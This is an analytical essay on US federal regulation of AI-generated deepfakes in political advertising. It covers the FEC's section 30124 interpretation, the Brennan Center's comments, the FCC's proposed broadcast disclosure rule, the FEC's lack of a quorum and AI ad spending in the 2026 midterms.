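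Cooksey's other arguments are weaker. He cited the bills before Congress as further evidence that the FEC lacked authority. But legislators often propose to clarify a power an agency may already have. The U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), for instance, is worded as a clarification that section 30124 includes misrepresentation through AI.

He also argued that the FEC had little evidence on which to base a rule, because campaigns had not used AI much and people could still recognise a lot of what it produced. He reported that the agency had not yet considered any enforcement case or advisory opinion involving AI. This was a reasonable case for waiting in 2024, but it is weaker now. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the imitations in recent elections as almost indistinguishable from real people.

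On the First Amendment, Cooksey predicted that a court would strike down a ban on deceptive AI ads because less restrictive measures were available. He cited a passage in *Citizens United* that describes disclosure as one such measure. But Public Citizen's petition would have allowed any deepfake that carried a clear disclosure, so Cooksey was partly arguing against a stricter rule than the one requested. He also objected that the FEC would have to separate unlawful fakes from satire and had no experience doing so, and both points apply to the actual proposal.

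After the vote, Public Citizen co-president Gilbert called the decision "spineless and shameful", according to Common Dreams' *FEC inaction betrays its mission, leaves elections vulnerable*, although she acknowledged that the FEC had reaffirmed that fraudulent election material is unacceptable in any medium. Her co-president, Robert Weissman, had already insisted in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the agency's authority fitted deepfakes exactly. Neither addressed the LaMalfa precedent in these statements.

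### How Weiner reads the law

On the day of the FEC's decision, Weiner and his co-signers called the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation "relatively narrow" in a Brennan Center comment to the FCC. They wrote that, based on the new interpretive rule, the ban probably covers deepfakes only when one candidate pretends to be acting on behalf of another, or when someone uses a candidate's likeness or identity for fundraising. The vast majority of the ads the FCC proposed to regulate would fall into neither category.

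This is compatible with the Center's 2023 comment, though it sounds more pessimistic. In 2023 the Center wanted the FEC to use the same law against deepfakes in rivals' ads, but it was describing what the FEC could do if it updated its rules, and even then it expected Congress to do most of the regulating. Weiner was describing what was left after the FEC had refused to update its rules.

The purpose of each document also matters. In 2023 the Center wanted to persuade the FEC that it had enough power to act, so it emphasised how much the law could cover. In 2024 Weiner wanted to persuade the FCC that the FEC's powers left plenty for another agency to do, so it helped him to emphasise the gaps. That doesn't make either reading wrong. But Weiner does not say in his comment whether he thought the FEC had interpreted the statute correctly, or discuss whether a cloned voice counts as "acting on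 behalf" of its victim.

Weiner's summary of the fundraising part is also slightly too broad. If a candidate puts a deepfake of her opponent in an email asking her own supporters for money, she is using his likeness for fundraising. But section 30124(b) would not apply, because she is not pretending to raise money for him.

### One clip, four sponsors

Whether section 30124 applies to the cloned voice in the hospital ad depends almost entirely on who releases the clip and what they say about themselves.

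If the candidate runs the ad on television with a truthful "paid for by" notice, the FEC would probably find no violation. Section 30124(a) covers her, and she wants her opponent to lose votes. But viewers can see from the notice that the ad is hers, and Lee Goodman, then a commissioner, wrote in a 2018 policy statement that an accurate notice creates a strong presumption against misrepresentation. Public Citizen's proposed rule would have covered this ad, because a "paid for by" notice does not disclose that the voice is fake.

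Suppose she posts the recording online without saying who made it. Leaving out a required sponsorship notice can violate a separate part of FECA, but it does not automatically prove fraudulent misrepresentation. If she presents the clip as a message from her opponent's own campaign, perhaps with his logo, the case closely resembles Tuchman's letter. If the clip simply appears as a leaked recording, the outcome is harder to predict, because listeners would think the opponent was the speaker but not necessarily that he had released it. A clear FEC regulation would have been most useful in this situation.

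A super PAC could release the same clip without breaking section 30124(a), provided it was not acting as the candidate's agent. The 2023 ad with Donald Trump's synthetic voice came from a super PAC. In its October 2023 *Comment to FEC*, Public Citizen acknowledged that any regulation under the current law would not address abuses by outside groups. Even if the petition had fully succeeded, it would have left a large gap, and candidates could have relied on friendly groups to run the worst material.

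The result changes again if a swindler with no connection to the candidate's campaign plays the clip in an online appeal for donations to it. This violates section 30124(b), but mainly because he claims to represent her, so he would be just as guilty if the recording were genuine. The law would apply to the deepfake more directly if he used the cloned voice to ask for money in the opponent's name.

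In September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a congressional candidate in Wisconsin, demanded that Representative Derrick Van Orden stop running attack ads that they said contained fabricated AI footage of her (Raw Story, *MAGA lawmaker gets scathing warning about 'AI slop' ads*, 2026). *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider turn to lawyers. Section 30124(a) applies to Van Orden because he is a federal candidate. But on Cooksey's reading, the ads would not violate it if they truthfully stated who paid for them, even if the footage was fabricated.

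In Maine, a PAC supporting Jonathan Bush for governor ran an ad made up entirely of deepfakes of his Republican rival Robert Charles, as Axios reported in *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). One shows Charles holding bags of money while Barack Obama rests a hand on his shoulder. Section 30124(a) does not cover this ad, both because the sponsor is a PAC and because the race is not federal. The changes Weiner wants in federal campaign law might not cover a governor's race either, which is one reason state laws would still matter.

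### An agency without a quorum

The FEC had promised to settle the hard questions case by case, but it lost the ability to decide cases a little over seven months later.

The FEC needs at least four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. Two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired Weintraub, which left the agency without a quorum from the start of May 2025. Trainor left five months later to run for Congress. Since then the only members have been Broussard and Lindenbaum, both Democrats. The New York Times called this lapse the agency's longest period without a quorum in half a century, as quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

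The FEC therefore could not penalise anyone for a deceptive ad during the 2026 midterms, even if the ad clearly broke the law. It also could not tell a campaign in advance whether a planned use of AI was legal, or reconsider its decision not to write the regulation. Its staff still published campaign finance reports and flagged excessive contributions.

Some members of Congress kept asking the FEC for help. In July 2026 two House members, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, wrote to the FEC and three other agencies about the risks AI posed to the midterms and urged the four to work together (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) opens with that request and reports that the FEC was unable to enforce the law.

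A lawsuit over the FEC's inaction would have come too late. If Cooke had filed a complaint on the day her lawyers' letter became public, the usual 120-day wait before suing would have lasted until late January 2027, almost three months after the election.

By December 2026 the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). About a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Any complaints about deepfakes in the midterms would be much newer, so they may have to wait while the agency deals with the cases near the limit. Retirements and resignations have also left the agency with fewer experienced staff.

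Weiner does not appear to have commented publicly on this lapse. His institution, the Brennan Center, had already complained in 2019 that the evenly split commission often could not agree even on personnel and that important posts sat vacant for years, in a passage quoted by the watchdog group Accountable.US (2023).

The Senate may soon fill two of the FEC's vacancies. On December 1, 2026, the Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, as Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on December 7. Their confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two Democrats and two Republicans. The agency needs four votes to act, so all four would have to agree before it could penalise anyone for a deepfake or write a rule about deepfakes.

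## Should broadcasters have to disclose AI in political ads?

While the FEC was still considering Public Citizen's petition, the FCC proposed to make broadcasters label AI in political ads. The proposal would still have allowed anyone to use AI in an ad. Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who then chaired the FCC, announced the plan in May 2024. The commissioners adopted the proposal in July by a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

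### How the rule would have worked

Under the FCC's July 2024 notice, in MB Docket 24-211, a station that agrees to sell time for a political ad must ask the buyer in writing whether the ad contains AI-generated content. If the buyer says yes, the station must make an announcement just before or during the ad: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." The announcement must be spoken on radio, but on television it can be text that stays on screen for at least four seconds. The station must also put the sentence in its political file, the public record of political ad purchases it already has to keep.

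If the buyer says the ad contains no AI, the station has nothing more to do. The FCC asked for comments on what should happen if the buyer doesn't reply, or if a "credible third party" tells the station that the ad does contain AI. So in the hospital case, the candidate could deny using AI, and the FCC hadn't decided whether the station would have to act on her opponent's complaint.

The rule would cover ads by candidates for any public office, as well as other paid political messages. It would therefore cover the Maine PAC's deepfake of Robert Charles if the ad ran on television, even though federal campaign law does not. The rule would apply to radio and television stations, and to cable and satellite companies for programming they control. It would not apply to social media, websites or streaming services, because the FCC claimed no authority over them.

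The FCC's definition of AI-generated content covers pictures, sound and video made using "computational technology or other machine-based system" if they show a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or "an event, circumstance, or situation". It specifically includes AI-generated voices and actors. The definition applies whether or not the content would mislead anyone.

### What Weiner wanted to change

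Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry signed the Brennan Center comment on September 19, 2024, the last day for replies. They supported the proposal but called its definition "both over and under-inclusive". They argued that it would lead to too many labels because it covered any use of AI, however trivial, and cited the same concern from NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. They also said the definition seemed to omit cheapfakes.

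Their version would require a label only if the ad would give a "reasonable viewer or listener" a substantially different understanding of what happened, regardless of which tool the advertiser used. The 2025 agenda later proposed a similar standard.

The announcement would have to change too, since a station could not truthfully attribute a Photoshop edit to AI. They suggested a notice that "artificial intelligence or other technical means" had substantially manipulated information in the ad. "Manipulated" is a more useful warning than "generated", but advertisers would like it less and have more reason to challenge it in court. Viewers would not learn from either wording which part of the ad is fake.

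Weiner and his co-signers also wanted each station to keep a policy on file requiring advertisers to answer its question truthfully, citing a New York law as a model. This would fill a gap in the FCC's draft, which required stations to ask but did not require advertisers to tell the truth. They did not explain what a station should do about an advertiser who lies. It could refuse a super PAC's ad, but federal law forbids stations to censor ads by candidates. The policy would therefore be hardest to enforce against candidates, who are among the people Weiner most wants to regulate.

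### Three ads under the two definitions

Suppose a candidate films a real speech in front of a blank wall, and her staff use AI to replace the wall with a pleasant main street. Viewers learn nothing false about her. Weiner's test would not require a label, but the FCC's definition probably would, because AI generated part of an image that depicts her.

The cloned voice in the hospital ad needs a label under both definitions.

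A deceptive Photoshop edit is less straightforward. Say a campaign worker alters a photo by hand so that the opponent appears to be shaking hands with a convicted fraudster. Weiner's test covers this, and his comment assumes that the FCC's definition does not. Read literally, the definition would include the edit, because Photoshop is a "computational technology" and the photo depicts a person's conduct. But the context suggests that the FCC did not mean to include it, because the agency was defining "AI-generated content" and elsewhere in the notice describes Photoshop as a tool that people used to manipulate political images before AI. The required announcement would also be untrue for a photo edited by hand. An advertiser could reasonably tell the station that the ad contained no AI, and Weiner's amendment would remove the doubt about whether the rule covers such edits.

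The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a bipartisan trade group that opposed the rule, read the definition in two conflicting ways. It complained that a campaign would have to disclose using AI to change a candidate's hair colour, while a rival could run a deceptive attack ad without a label if it edited the ad manually. But it also argued that "computational technology" could cover virtually all political ads, which would include the manually edited one. Both readings are plausible, which is a good reason to rewrite the definition. In its *Comments to the FCC on AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF also objected to the arbitrary line between AI and other content.

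Weiner's test deals with much of this criticism, but it is harder to apply. Advertisers usually know whether they used AI, but under this test they would have to judge whether the ad would give a reasonable viewer a substantially different understanding of events, and they have a motive to say no. The candidate behind the hospital ad might insist that the cloned voice fairly summarises her opponent's voting record. The station would then have to accept her answer or assess the ad itself.

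### The burden on stations

Weiner and his co-signers called the burden on broadcasters "negligible". Stations already air sponsorship notices and keep political files, so the only new tasks would be asking the question and adopting the policy. This argument is convincing for an ordinary local ad, at least if the station can rely on the advertiser's answer. It is less convincing for an ad inside a network programme, where the station may have no contact with the buyer and no practical way to insert an announcement. The FCC asked about such ads, but Weiner's comment doesn't discuss them.

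The AAPC calculated that the AI announcement and the existing candidate-approval notice would together take almost eight seconds of a 30-second ad. That overstates the time lost on television, where the AI notice could appear as text while the ad continued. The objection is stronger for radio. Pillsbury pointed out that commercial breaks have a fixed length, so an announcement before an ad would take time from a programme or another advertiser.

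Pillsbury also warned of conflict with state laws. Most state disclosure rules covered only deceptive uses of AI, whereas the FCC's would cover even an ad that used AI only to adjust the contrast. A station might have to run two differently worded labels on one ad. Weiner's narrower test would bring the federal rule closer to state laws, but it would not make the wording of the labels match. His comment cites California's and New York's laws as precedents.

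Weiner thought an FCC rule could fill a gap, because several states "exclude ads aired by broadcast stations". But the examples in his footnote are more limited. Michigan, for instance, exempts the stations from penalties, which does not necessarily excuse the advertiser.

### The dispute with the FEC

The FCC's two Republicans, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) argued that Congress had given the FEC exclusive authority over campaign finance law, including disclosures in political ads on television and radio. He relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service* (1988), in which a federal appeals court held that the Postal Service could not impose its own disclaimers on mail soliciting political contributions. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, had already warned Rosenworcel that her plan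 would intrude on his agency's jurisdiction and "sow chaos" among campaigns.

The FCC replied that the FEC does not oversee television and radio stations, as Radio World reported, and has no authority over independent issue campaigns or state and local elections.

Not everyone at the FEC agreed with Cooksey. Weintraub (2024), the agency's Democratic vice chair, wrote to Rosenworcel that no single agency could deal with every aspect of AI in elections. She wanted the FEC and the FCC to write rules within their own jurisdictions. However, she sent her letter before the FCC had published its proposal, so she was not endorsing the proposal's definition. She also left it to the FCC to interpret its own powers.

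Weiner and his co-signers answered that the FCC has long imposed its own safeguards on political ads alongside the FEC's. They also used the FEC's interpretive rule, adopted the same day, to show how few deepfakes the FEC's law was likely to cover. The timing helped them, because Carr had argued in July that the FCC should hold back while the FEC was "actively considering" the issue.

Carr's claim that the FEC has exclusive authority is weak for state races and most issue ads, where the FEC has little or no power, but stronger for federal candidates. Even there, a court might distinguish *Galliano*, because federal campaign law requires notices about who paid for an ad but not about its use of AI.

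Even if the FEC's authority is not exclusive, the FCC needs its own authority to act. Carr said the FCC's powers over candidate ads were limited to equal access to airtime, public records and the identity of sponsors. The FCC relied mainly on a general power to make rules in the public interest, which it had used before to regulate broadcast contests. It acknowledged that this power does not apply to cable operators and asked commenters whether another provision would. Carr also said courts would not defer to the FCC's interpretation, because the Supreme Court had just ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

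Weiner makes a better case that the rule would be useful than that it would be lawful. In their comment, he and his co-signers simply agree with other groups that the rule is within the FCC's jurisdiction, and they don't address *Galliano* or *Loper Bright*. FIRE argued in a comment filed the same day that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rules.

### Free speech and the online gap

On free speech, Weiner made the familiar argument that disclosure informs voters without preventing anyone from speaking. The FCC could add that broadcasters have less First Amendment protection than other media. It expected courts to apply at most intermediate scrutiny to the stations, though it thought the rule would survive strict scrutiny too. An advertiser could still sue over its own rights, and the California ruling on labels for parody shows that a court might be less lenient in that case.

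Carr worried more about the FCC's reasoning, which he argued could make the agency "the nation's speech police". The FCC had cited its old policy that stations should take reasonable measures to eliminate "false, misleading, or deceptive matter". If the FCC could regulate whatever might mislead people, he saw no reason it would stop at AI or political ads.

Weiner's changes would help with some of Carr's objections but strengthen this one. The original proposal bases disclosure on how an advertiser made an ad, while Weiner would base it on whether the result misleads. To show how such judgements shift, Carr wrote that the New York Times criticised videos of President Biden's frailty as misleading "cheap fakes" in June 2024, but treated the same footage as evidence of decline after Biden's poor debate. Weiner could answer that his test would not require a label on genuine footage, because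 nobody has substantially modified it. Selectively edited footage would be harder to classify.

Another of Carr's examples is a stronger objection to the FCC's proposal than to Weiner's. He asked whether anyone watching Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy Girl" ad would think the child had actually died in a nuclear strike. A reasonable viewer would not, so an AI-made version of the ad would probably need no label under Weiner's test, though the FCC's proposal would require one.

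Carr, the AAPC and Pillsbury all objected that the same ad would carry a label on television but not online. Viewers used to labels might then assume an unlabelled online ad was real. None of the three cited evidence that people reason this way, but it seems likely that some would. Pillsbury also expected advertisers to move AI ads online to avoid the label.

Weiner argued that television and radio were still a major source of information for voters, citing a forecast that traditional media would receive more than 70% of political ad spending in 2024. That argument is losing force as streaming's share grows. By mid-May 2026, streaming alone accounted for nearly 30% of the election ad spending tracked by the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that Franz and Ridout help direct (*Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*).

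### What became of the proposal

The FCC had hoped to finish before the 2024 election but did not. The law firm Wiley had noted that July, in *FCC Releases NPRM on AI Disclosure Requirements for Political Ads* (2024), that the agency was unlikely to finish in time. Donald Trump won the election and made Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025.

In April 2025 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *FCC transparency requirements for Artificial Intelligence generated content in political advertisements* still listed the proposal as in consultation, with no step after the comment deadline. It is unclear whether the FCC has since closed the docket or left it alone, but no rule was in force for the midterms. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI though they did not have to. The proposal has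 little chance while Carr, who called it "as misguided as it is unlawful", runs the agency.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The $80 million that Franz and Ridout reported in October comes from a count of 164 ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published on September 4. The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having their own staff look for signs of AI. The count covers broadcast television, streaming and digital ads, and uses spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. They found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads, which accounted for 78% of the spending. Average spending per ad was therefore about 60% higher for unlabelled ads than for labelled ones.

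The Wesleyan Media Project first counted $19.7 million of spending on political ads made with AI by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By mid-October, the total had reached $137 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026) and covered 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Part of the increase presumably reflects the usual rush of advertising before an election, and part may reflect more thorough searching. By comparison, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to October 11. More than 70% of the AI-made videos had no AI disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

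After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) relayed a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter, along with the claim that this was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That would put 2024 spending at no more than about $62,000, which seems far too low for a cycle that included the super PAC ad with Trump's synthetic voice. The rise is real, but the multiple is probably so large mainly because so little of the 2024 spending was counted.

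These figures support Weiner's view that voluntary disclosure and a patchwork of state laws leave most AI advertising unlabelled. The true unlabelled share could be higher than 69%, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find. But the researchers counted any ad they knew AI had generated or enhanced, including harmless ones, so the totals do not show how many ads misled voters or how many would need a label under Weiner's test. The totals also include streaming and digital ads, which the FCC's rule would not have covered.

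Republican candidates and groups supporting them also accounted for 83% of the spending in the September count. For now, a labelling rule would mostly affect Republican advertisers, which gives a Republican-led FCC another reason not to revive one.

The least discussed part of the FCC's proposal, the notice in the political file, would have made it easier to count political ads that use AI. Researchers could have looked up which television and radio ads the buyers had declared to contain AI, and relied less on news reports and their own ability to spot it. Weiner's narrower test would make those records less complete, because advertisers would not have to declare uses of AI that didn't mislead anyone.
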